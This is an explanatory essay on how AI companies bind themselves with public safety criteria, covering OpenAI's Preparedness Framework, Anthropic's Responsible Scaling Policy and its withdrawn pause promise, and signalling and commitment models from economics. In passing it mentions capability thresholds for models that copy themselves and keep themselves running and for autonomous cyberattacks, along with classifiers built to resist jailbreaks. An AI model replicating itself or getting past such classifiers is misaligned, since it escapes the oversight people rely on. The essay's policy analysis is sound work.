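# How AI companies bind themselves with public success criteria

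## What it means for a company to set itself a test it could fail

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish missions, safety policies, research targets, and promises to governments. Only some of these statements could turn out to be wrong. Two statements from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show the difference.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks from its models, opens by stating the company's mission "to ensure that AGI (artificial general intelligence) benefits all of humanity". In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern", an AI system that does research on AI, by September 2026. "We may totally fail at this goal," he wrote, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

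No event could contradict the mission. If AGI went badly for most people, the mission would still be the mission, and OpenAI could still say that it was working towards it. The intern goal was exposed in a way the mission is not, because September 2026 had to come, and by its end OpenAI would either have such a system or not, give or take some argument about what counts as an intern. (OpenAI announced that month that it had met the goal, by its own measurements.)

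A public success criterion is a published statement of what a company will achieve or keep to, specific enough that outsiders could tell if the company failed. A target that managers keep to themselves does not qualify, however exact it is. Neither does a published promise to act responsibly, because a company can consider almost anything it does responsible. A criterion can meet this definition even if its goal is easy to reach or hardly worth reaching.

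### The six parts of a criterion

A complete criterion has six parts. The first is the measure, which is whatever someone will look at, such as a test score, a sum of money or the existence of a document. The second is the bar, the value that the measure must reach or stay under. The third is the date or trigger that determines when the measure is checked. A trigger is an event, such as a model gaining some dangerous ability, that may happen at any time or never. The fourth is the judge who decides whether the measure met the bar, which may be the company itself, its board, an auditor or a court. The fifth is what happens after a failure. The sixth is the rule for changing the text, which covers who may rewrite it, what notice they must give and whether the old version stays public.

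Few criteria have all six. The table compares the intern goal, as stated in the opening paragraph of Altman's post (which *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces), with one entry from the Preparedness Framework. That entry describes the Critical level of AI's ability to improve AI, the higher of OpenAI's two danger levels.

| Part | Research intern goal | Critical threshold for AI self-improvement |
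|---|---|---|
| Measure | The existence of an "intern", with no test for one | The time OpenAI needs to produce a new generation of model, or the existence of a superhuman research agent |
| Bar | None | For the time measure, one-fifth of what equal progress took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Date or trigger | September 2026 | Whenever a model reaches the bar |
| Judge | None | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides, a board committee oversees |
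| What follows a failure | Nothing | Corrective action inside the company, if an employee reports a violation and the report holds up |
| Changing the text | No rule | OpenAI may update it, and may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, filled some of the gaps in the left-hand column on a livestream with Altman. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he described a tool that could form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with limited human supervision. His description gives outsiders more to judge by, but it still doesn't include a number. The right-hand column is much fuller, but everyone in it who judges or corrects anything works for OpenAI or sits on its board. To use the clause about rivals, OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has released such a model, then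 acknowledge the adjustment publicly, find that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The two columns also describe similar things. Altman's post set a further goal, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and fully automated AI research is close to what OpenAI's framework treats as Critical. OpenAI's commitments could therefore conflict, because the same achievement could count as a success under the research goal and as grounds for halting development under the safety policy.

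### Frontier safety frameworks

AI companies have made many of their testable promises in frontier safety frameworks, which are their published policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. A framework usually starts with a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The company describes a capability threshold, the level at which that ability would become a serious danger. It tests its models for the ability and names the safeguards it will have in place once a model reaches the threshold.

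Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks. The frameworks differ in how severe an outcome must be to fall within their scope. OpenAI's covers events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's covers worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

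Three documents from these two companies supply most of the evidence on how such promises work.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which reached version 3.4 in July 2026, sets out capability thresholds, the company's own plans at each threshold, and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also commits in it to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

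Anthropic introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals, with version 3.0 of its RSP. It describes the roadmap as a "forcing function", meaning that public goals make its departments prioritize the work. Anthropic shares an unredacted version with its board and all full-time staff.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. It requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High, and during development if a model reaches Critical.

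### Four kinds of criterion

Dated goals are the simplest kind, since they fall due on a stated day whatever else happens. One goal on the Roadmap is for Anthropic to publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026. These are independent testers who get deeper access to a company's models and internal information than outside testers usually have. On 16 December, anyone will be able to check whether the proposal exists and whether it covers the evaluators' funding, access and independence, the subjects Anthropic named in advance, but the goal sets no standard for its quality.

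An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is observed. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is an example. One way for a model to reach it is to find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, with no human intervention. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI would break the promise only if it continued development before then. If-then commitments are hard to assess from outside because nobody learns whether the company will keep its word until a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI put a model at the Critical level for the first time in September 2026, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic once had a broader commitment of the same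 type. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause the following year.

A standing limit on a model's measured behaviour applies for as long as the model is in use, with no deadline or triggering event. In its purest form, the limit would be a number. For example, a company could promise that fewer than one in a thousand attempts to extract weapons instructions from its model will succeed. OpenAI's framework partly does this by calling for an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but OpenAI chooses the safeguard and the figure afresh for each deployment. The nearest equivalent in the RSP is a minimum standard for the safeguards themselves. For models that could help people with basic technical training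 make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on a package of protections it calls ASL-3. The package includes filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which are separate AI models that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

The floor is a weaker commitment than a limit on behaviour would be. Anthropic says it can maintain the rigour of its protections but cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, who keep adapting. That seems a fair description of the problem, but it also means a wave of successful attacks would not by itself show that Anthropic had broken its promise.

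A company that pledges resources commits to what it will spend, but not to what the spending will achieve. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs OpenAI, pledged $25 billion to programmes including health, disease research, cybersecurity and managing the transition to AGI. Outsiders can count money more easily than they can measure safety. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported the sum without any date for spending it, and without a deadline outsiders can't tell when a pledge has been missed. Pledges can also support other kinds of criteria. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed itself to a minimum of staff or investment for the goals on its Roadmap, at relatively low cost. A shortfall would then have been visible before the goals came due.

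### A short chronology

- July and September 2023: fifteen companies, in two groups, give the White House voluntary commitments on testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content, as the law firm Akin Gump recorded in *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
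- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models.
- February 2026: Anthropic (2026) releases version 3.0 of the RSP, a complete rewrite.
- September 2026: six companies sign a White House accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

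### Why a precise criterion may still not bind

A success criterion binds a company only if it leads the company to do something it would otherwise have skipped. A criterion can be public and precise without having that effect.

The first RSP gave Anthropic three months between rounds of tests for dangerous abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished the latest round three days late. The company judged the risk minimal and said the extra time had produced better tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial, the reason for the longer interval was sensible, and Anthropic volunteered the information. Still, the requirement was very exact for a commitment of this kind, and Anthropic changed it after failing to meet it.

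Anthropic writes in the RSP that the Roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and it promises to grade its progress on them openly. The penalty for falling short is reputational. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has said it would "reflect poorly" on the company. Anthropic has already moved or retired some of the goals, and others would be hard to fail. For example, Anthropic is to publish either a proposal on how governments might target the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one by 15 January 2027. It would miss this goal only if it published neither by that date.

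The White House accord has become more specific since it was signed, but no more enforceable. President Trump called it "morally binding" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026) and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The September text had no dates. In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to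 convene an independent board committee that will review compliance. A company that has hired no auditor by New Year's Day will plainly have missed its date, but the pledges remain voluntary and the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

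## How a promise that can fail informs outsiders and binds the company

If all six signatories of the White House accord each hire an auditor by 31 December, they will have kept that pledge. Outsiders will still have learned little about which company is most careful, because a careless company can hire an auditor about as easily as a careful one. The pledge could still have been worth making, because it might stop a company from putting off the hire when money is short, or help its safety staff win an argument with its finance department.

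A public success criterion can inform outsiders, hold a company to a plan that it will later want to drop, or get its departments to work together. These effects depend on different conditions, so a criterion that achieves one may not achieve the others.

### What outsiders can learn from talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or by breaking it. Such statements can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes an employer who must give a new worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer will learn nothing from her claim.

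A company describing its own safety is usually in the second situation. Customers, regulators and job applicants treat a company better if they believe it is careful, and a careless company wants that treatment as much as a careful one does.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) covers the case between these extremes, where the speaker wants to exaggerate but only up to a point. It shows that the speaker can then communicate only in ranges, and that listeners learn more when the two sides want more similar things.

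Suppose safety runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each company wants outsiders to place it 0.1 above its true position. Exact claims fail because every company would add 0.1, outsiders would subtract it, and companies would then add more. Two vague claims can still inform outsiders. Say that companies below 0.3 call themselves "adequate" and companies above 0.3 call themselves "strong". Outsiders will take "adequate" to mean 0.15, the average of its range, and "strong" to mean 0.65. A company at 0.3 would like outsiders to think 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference. Companies below 0.3 do better with "adequate", and those above it do better with "strong". Once companies want to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even these two claims stop being informative. This may be one reason companies describe their own safety so vaguely.

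A criterion that outsiders can check can tell them something about the company that sets it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts economists' models of communication on a continuum from cheap talk, where a speaker can lie freely, to verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can keep quiet but can't lie. A dated goal starts out close to cheap talk, since any company can announce one, and moves towards verifiable disclosure when the date arrives and outsiders can check the result. A company that announces such a goal risks failing publicly, and its willingness to take that risk is informative, provided that a worse company would have been less willing.

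### Costly signals

That proviso comes from work on job applicants. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, and a given amount of education costs the less productive ones twice as much in money and effort. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else, and that reaching this level costs a less productive applicant 1.5 and a more productive one 0.75. Studying would leave a less productive applicant with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25, compared with 1 for not studying, so only the more productive applicants study. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even though education in this example teaches nothing useful.

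The signal works because it is easier for the better applicants to acquire. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice. Spence also found that raising the requirement further, within the range where it works, makes the good applicants do more without improving the sorting. A company's test likewise needs to be hard enough to put off careless companies, but outsiders learn nothing more about who is careful if it is harder than that.

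Spence also described a less encouraging outcome, in which all applicants get the same education because employers would think badly of anyone without it. Employers then can't use education to tell applicants apart. Frontier safety frameworks may be moving toward the same outcome. Now that twelve companies have one, a company without a framework might look negligent, but outsiders can't infer much about a company from its having one.

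Spence's applicants pay for their education whatever happens next, but a company that sets itself a test incurs a cost only if it fails. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the second kind of signal "tying hands" and lists three others that a government or AI company could use. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities. Installment costs fall due over time, as with continuing checks on an AI system. Reducible costs are also incurred at the start, but the sender can recover them through its later conduct. CSET's example is investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

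*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) tested all four in experiments. Each could make a signal more credible when its costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. The study was about international relations, so the result may not apply to companies. If it does, a goal whose only penalty for failure is mild embarrassment will not persuade many people.

### A numerical model of a public test

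A small model, with invented numbers and arbitrary units, shows when a test separates careful companies from careless ones. A company that announces nothing gets 0. A company that announces a test gains 10 in trust, recruits or goodwill from regulators, but loses L if it fails and outsiders notice. A careful company passes with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.4.

If outsiders notice every failure, a careful company can expect 10 − 0.1L from announcing the test, and a careless company 10 − 0.6L. The careful company therefore gains from announcing whenever L is below 100, but the careless company gains only when L is below about 16.7. Between those two values, only the careful company has a reason to announce, so outsiders can identify it before it takes the test. At L = 30, for example, the careful company can expect 10 − 3 = 7, while the careless company can expect 10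 − 18 = −8.

If the penalty is below 16.7, both companies announce. If it is above 100, neither does, because even a careful company fails one time in ten, so its expected penalty is larger than what it gains by announcing. The table shows what happens when the test changes.

| Version of the test | Careful company at L = 30 | Careless company at L = 30 | Penalties at which only the careful company gains |
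|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, every failure noticed | +7 | −8 | 16.7 to 100 |
| Easy bar (pass rates 0.99 and 0.95) | +9.7 | +8.5 | 200 to 1,000 |
| Original bar, a quarter of failures noticed | +9.25 | +5.5 | 66.7 to 400 |
| Test so vague that everyone passes | +10 | +10 | None |
| Very hard bar (pass rates 0.3 and 0.05) | −11 | −18.5 | 10.5 to 14.3 |

An easy bar could still separate the two companies, but only if the penalty for failure exceeded 200, twenty times the value of the announcement. Anthropic's goal of publishing either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation for not publishing one is close to this case. Poor detection also makes the companies harder to tell apart. When outsiders notice only a quarter of failures, the careless company's expected loss falls from 18 to 4.5, and it comes out 5.5 ahead. Internal safety tests have this problem because outsiders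 may hear of a late or skipped test only if the company tells them. With a vague success criterion, no penalty is large enough, because no company ever incurs it. OpenAI's research intern goal came close to that when Altman announced it without a measure or a bar.

The very hard bar fails in the opposite way. At L = 30, it deters the careful company as well, and only a tiny range of penalties would work.

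Outsiders can also learn from the result of a test, even when both kinds of company have announced one. Suppose half of all companies are careful. An outsider who sees a company pass the original bar should raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to 69%, and one who sees it fail should lower it to 14%. Passing the easy bar raises the probability only to 51%. If outsiders hear about a quarter of failures on the original bar, hearing of no failure raises the probability to 53%.

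The model's most doubtful assumption is that failure hurts both companies equally. A company known for safety has more reputation to lose than one that nobody trusted. If the careful company lost 150 from a failure and the careless one lost 10, announcing the original test would leave the careful company 5 worse off on average and the careless one 4 better off. The test would then attract the careless company instead of the careful one. Something like this could happen in practice. Williams and Freund reported that when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, some people lost trust in its commitments generally. A company that had never made such a promise could not have lost trust in that way.

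### Holding a company to its own plan

Even if outsiders correctly identify a company as careful, they still need to know what it will do when keeping its promise would hurt its business. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why this is hard to predict from good intentions. The problem, called time inconsistency, is that the plan that is best when announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

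One of their examples is a flood plain. A government that doesn't want houses there could discourage building by refusing to pay for dams. But once the houses exist, the dams are worth their cost, so the government will build them. People expect this and build the houses. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everybody copy it, but an inventor who expected this would have had less reason to invent.

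Kydland and Prescott assume that the government in these examples weighs the whole future correctly. But its decision also affected people before the government made it, because they predicted it and acted on the prediction. By the time the government decides, that effect is over, so a government that simply chooses the best available action has no reason to count it.

An AI company that promises to stop at a capability threshold gets many of the benefits early, when safety-minded researchers join it and regulators give it the benefit of the doubt. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company has already had most of those benefits, but all the disadvantages of stopping are still to come. Even executives who made the promise sincerely may then think it sensible to continue.

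Some promises don't have this weakness. Farrell and Rabin call a statement about one's plans "self-committing" if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. Someone who tells a friend which restaurant she is going to will want to go there, because she expects the friend to turn up. When two people share the proceeds of a project and each does better by slacking, a promise to work hard is not self-committing, because the speaker would rather slack whether or not the other person believes her. A promise to halt AI development has the same defect, so the company needs some other reason to keep it.

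One solution is to remove the tempting option. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can strengthen their position by giving up choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it, for example, makes its threat to stand and fight believable. Schelling pointed out that the right to be sued is valuable to a corporation for the same reason. Without it, nobody would have grounds to lend to the corporation or sign a contract with it.

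The political theorist Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses to make a similar point about individuals in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears. Elster also applied the idea to societies that bind themselves with constitutions, but by *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he had come to think that the people who write a constitution are often binding others, such as their political opponents or later generations. He also questioned whether a society can bind itself at all, since it has no outside party, like Ulysses's crew, to enforce the limits.

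Both doubts apply to companies. The executives who adopt a safety policy may be binding their successors or a rival department more than themselves. And if a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, it can release itself from the commitment. Most voluntary criteria leave every option open to the company and only make some of them less attractive.

### When the price is high enough

The price has to exceed the temptation. Let G be what a company gains by breaking a promise, d the chance that outsiders detect the breach, and L the penalty if they do. Breaking the promise is worth G − dL on average, and keeping it is worth 0. A company that cares only about these amounts will keep its promise while

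G < d × L.

With L = 30 and d = 0.25, the right-hand side is 7.5, so the company keeps its promise if breaking it would gain 7 and breaks it if the gain would be 8. If detection were certain, the same penalty would deter the company from breaking its promise for any gain below 30. To deter it when the gain is 20, the penalty would have to rise above 80 or the chance of detection above two-thirds, with the other unchanged. A company can also lower d, for instance by quietly removing a goal before its date. The best evidence on the size of L in practice comes from measured penalties for missed targets in other fields.

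The condition doesn't account for conscience. Executives who hate breaking promises, or who believe the promised action is right anyway, will keep a promise longer than it predicts. But outsiders can't see how strong those motives are, and a careless company would claim to have them too.

Temptations also change after a company has made its promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study this problem for countries, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. If the penalty is too small, an aggressive government could act with restraint until it had the advantage, then break its word. They add that governments change, and the same leaders may want different things once they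 have more power.

Companies have both problems on a smaller scale. Suppose the gain from breaking a promise starts at 2 and doubles every year. If d × L stays at 7.5, the promise holds for two years, until the gain reaches 8, and then fails even if the company made it honestly. Patell and Guest also question whether the audience would punish a broken promise at all, since American voters might not mind if their government broke its word to a foreign rival and they benefited. Investors and customers might be just as forgiving of an AI company that dropped a safety promise to release a better product.

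Raising the penalty, L in the condition above, can backfire when the company grades itself, because it gives the company a stronger motive to reduce d. Under Anthropic's old policy, concluding that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds could have obliged the company to pause. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's worry that this gave it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of the RSP, wrote in February 2026 that he had felt enormous pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

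Williams and Freund still saw value in the old promise. It meant that releasing a model without adequate protections would do more harm to Anthropic's reputation, and a pause would have been a credible signal that the company considered the danger serious. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would get the same reaction if Anthropic went ahead anyway. But they were less concerned about the change because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and because an escape clause had always let it lower its protections if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones.

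### Public goals as a forcing function

Anthropic now makes a more modest claim for its public goals. Its Roadmap page explains that many of them require people in different departments to coordinate across reporting lines, and that a clear public goal helps them do so. The RSP adds that such work can require sacrifices from several teams and can conflict with the company's short-term need to compete and make money. On this account, a goal can work as a forcing function even if no outsider ever punishes the company for missing it.

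Anthropic's main example is its ASL-3 standard. To meet it, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections for the relevant models in May 2025 and reports that the cost to the company was reasonable.

Karnofsky's account explains why a published policy might have mattered. He thinks researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the RSP had created pressure to make the models hard to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help). Researchers had to invent the classifiers, and engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked, decide on customers' requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same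 checks. Many of these people were busy with other work and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal that the leadership had already endorsed, and the executive in charge of it, the Responsible Scaling Officer, met regularly with the departments involved.

When Anthropic activated the protections, it published a report explaining why it believed they met the standard. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues later proposed to loosen something, others often objected that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

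His account is more believable because it includes cases that went less well. The security half of ASL-3 focused the company's efforts, but staff disagreed about what it required. Some thought that even technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal a model, while others had a much lower standard in mind. Karnofsky worries that the company concentrated on a few prominent measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems, and may have neglected duller improvements. The next level, ASL-4, did not create comparable urgency. Its goals were so daunting and abstract that the only options seemed to be long shots and ordinary incremental work.

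He concluded that a forcing function works best with an ambitious but achievable target. He also thought that the threat of a pause had contributed less than people assumed, and that most of the effect came from everyone at the company knowing that a goal was public and had the leadership's support. If he is right, a goal that would fail as a signal or a binding promise could still change what the company does.

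### Would the work have happened anyway?

The ASL-3 story comes from the company that made the policy and from the person who led its revision. Even if both describe the events correctly, they could be wrong about the cause, because Anthropic had other reasons to block help with biological weapons, including legal risk, public criticism and its staff's convictions. Karnofsky himself was unsure whether the protections had deserved so much of the company's effort.

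Comparing Anthropic with its rivals doesn't show whether its commitment led it to build the classifiers. Anthropic notes that some other companies built similar ones. That could mean that companies would have built them anyway, or that Anthropic's example and the frameworks that followed had spread the practice. A better comparison would be a company that faced the same risks but had made no such commitment and had not been influenced by Anthropic, but there may not be one.

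Records from inside the company would be more useful. If plans and budgets from before September 2023 already provided for the classifiers, the policy probably added little. If staff and computing power moved to the work only after the policy required it, the case for a forcing function would be much stronger, particularly if managers also delayed a product or accepted lost sales. The customer complaints Karnofsky mentions are evidence of some commercial cost, though he gives no figures.

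Such records might show that a policy mattered without showing that it had to be public. Anthropic could help separate the effect of publicity from the effect of having a goal at all by comparing completion rates for goals it published and equally important goals it kept internal. The internal group could include any whole goals that appear only in the unredacted Roadmap that its staff see. The comparison would be fairest if Anthropic chose at random which goals to publish, since a company may prefer to publish the ones it expects to meet.

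The Roadmap's history contains some weaker evidence. Anthropic began checking a representative sample of its training data and rewards under a goal about keeping its model in line with its published principles. The checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and Anthropic stopped running them routinely. If the goal prompted the checks, it changed what the company did but didn't make its models safer.

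In another case Anthropic decided that it didn't need a public goal. In March 2026 it completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards, as the Roadmap had required. In May it announced a major project to improve those practices for certain future models, but declined to set a new dated goal because "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". If the project goes well, that will be some evidence that Anthropic can coordinate some large safety projects without a public deadline. But without one, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the project is late.

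## Why companies avoid such tests, and what competition does to them

Companies usually plan a good deal of safety work but tell outsiders little about what would count as failing at it. Anthropic did the same when it ran its data retention project without a public date. Most of the reasons for saying so little would apply equally to a bank or a drug company. AI companies also worry about competitors, because a company that promises to slow down may lose its place to one that has promised nothing.

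### The price of being exact

An exact promise gives journalists a simple story when a company breaks or drops it. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, TIME reported that the company had dropped its "flagship safety pledge". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that description. Journalists can't report that OpenAI has missed its mission, because the mission isn't exact enough to test.

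The risk grows with the number of goals. Suppose a company publishes ten goals and has a 90% chance of meeting each. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of meeting all ten is about 35% (0.9^10). It will probably miss at least one, and that one is likely to get more coverage than the other nine combined. A cautious press office could reasonably advise against publishing any of them.

Research is also hard to schedule. Executives can predict when a new office will open better than when researchers will solve a problem for the first time, and they may set the wrong criteria. Anthropic's first RSP called for the stricter ASL-3 protections if a model could copy itself and keep itself running. By October 2024 Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't warrant those protections, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further testing. In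 version 3.0 of the policy, it wrote that it could not yet say in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which protections the model would then need.

Lawyers also object to published numbers, because a plaintiff or regulator can quote them against the company. Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic calls its Roadmap entries "goals" rather than "commitments" in order to avoid violating new state laws on AI safety.

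### What executives do to meet a number

A published target can also distort the work it is supposed to measure. Some of the best evidence comes from research on company earnings targets. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. They asked what the executives' companies might do if, near the end of a quarter, they seemed likely to miss their earnings targets.

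About 80% of the executives said their company might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said it might delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value. Only about 8% said it might alter its accounting assumptions. Most of these executives were therefore more willing to change how the company operated than how it kept its accounts. About 78% would also give up some of the company's value to make earnings smoother from one period to the next: 52% a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large one.

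These answers are about hypothetical choices, and most of the people the researchers approached did not reply. But executives have no obvious reason to exaggerate behaviour that makes them look bad. The larger problem is applying the result to AI safety, because few safety goals put managers under as much pressure as quarterly earnings do. A public safety goal would probably distort their work less. Anthropic's original three-month testing schedule caused a mild distortion of this kind by rushing its staff.

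The survey also helps explain why companies avoid publishing targets. Executives said they tried not to disclose anything that would set a precedent they might struggle to maintain. Once a company has published a figure for two years, leaving it out in the third looks like bad news.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic accepted most of these risks in September 2023. Its first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required certain protections. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to protect them.

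Anthropic also built in a margin so that a pause would not come too late. It would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the level it feared. Suppose that danger begins at 6 units of effective compute and the tests trigger at 1. A model tested at 0.9 units would not trigger them. The next test would come at 3.6 units at the latest and would trigger, leaving at least 2.4 units before the danger level.

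When it announced the policy, Anthropic argued that a pause would give it a reason to solve safety problems, because solving them would let it resume. If other companies adopted the same system, they might compete to solve those problems first, in what Anthropic called a "race to the top".

The promise always had an exception, but the exception changed a great deal. Williams and Freund trace it through the successive versions.

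| Version | Anthropic's promise | When it could do less |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release whenever protections fall behind | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | A rival passes one of Anthropic's thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent protections |
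| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have strong protections and it does not | Any other situation |

Unlike the first exception, which covered something close to a war, the second covered ordinary competition. Several companies reach similar abilities within months of each other, so a rival will often be about to pass a threshold just when Anthropic would have to stop at it. From October 2024, the promise was therefore firm mainly if Anthropic had a long lead. Anthropic did say that if it used the second exception, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

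In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a supporting promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups. But without tests defined in advance, it is less clear when the company would have to pause.

Some outsiders had doubted the promise well before Anthropic withdrew it. One critic on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers read, argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to carry one out. The critic objected that Anthropic and its staff had described the policy in terms that led people to expect a pause, but did not think pausing would be wise while other companies carried on. Williams and Freund later wrote, similarly, that many people had understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct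 them.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It wrote in version 3.0 of its policy that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry, and the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. The old policy had tied Anthropic's protections to the danger of its own models, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now thought the combined danger from all companies was what mattered.

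Its conclusion depends on the belief that Anthropic does more good by working at the frontier than harm by helping to push it forward. People who reject that belief will see the argument as an excuse any company could use. The size of the loss also matters, since a two-week delay to one model would hardly remove a leading company from the field, while a two-year pause might. Anthropic could have promised a pause of limited length, but it withdrew the general promise instead. It also acted in advance, writing that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

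The other reason was the effect on Anthropic's own judgement, since a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced it to stop. Version 3.0 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached that level, and deciding that it has can require an outside review of its risk report and, if Anthropic is in the lead, a delay. Anthropic therefore still has an incentive to conclude that a model falls slightly short.

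### Honest weakness or lost discipline

Mowshowitz objected that version 3.0 contains almost nothing that could stop a release. He thought the old safety levels existed to force Anthropic to take an expensive step, or at least to admit that it hadn't. The new policy calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but he pointed out that Anthropic itself judges whether its argument is strong, and a company that badly wants to release a model can usually convince itself that it is.

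He also worried about preparation. A company that might have to pause needs plans for doing so, such as how to reassure customers and what other work to give its researchers. He feared that without the promise, Anthropic would lose the practical ability to pause and then stop considering the option.

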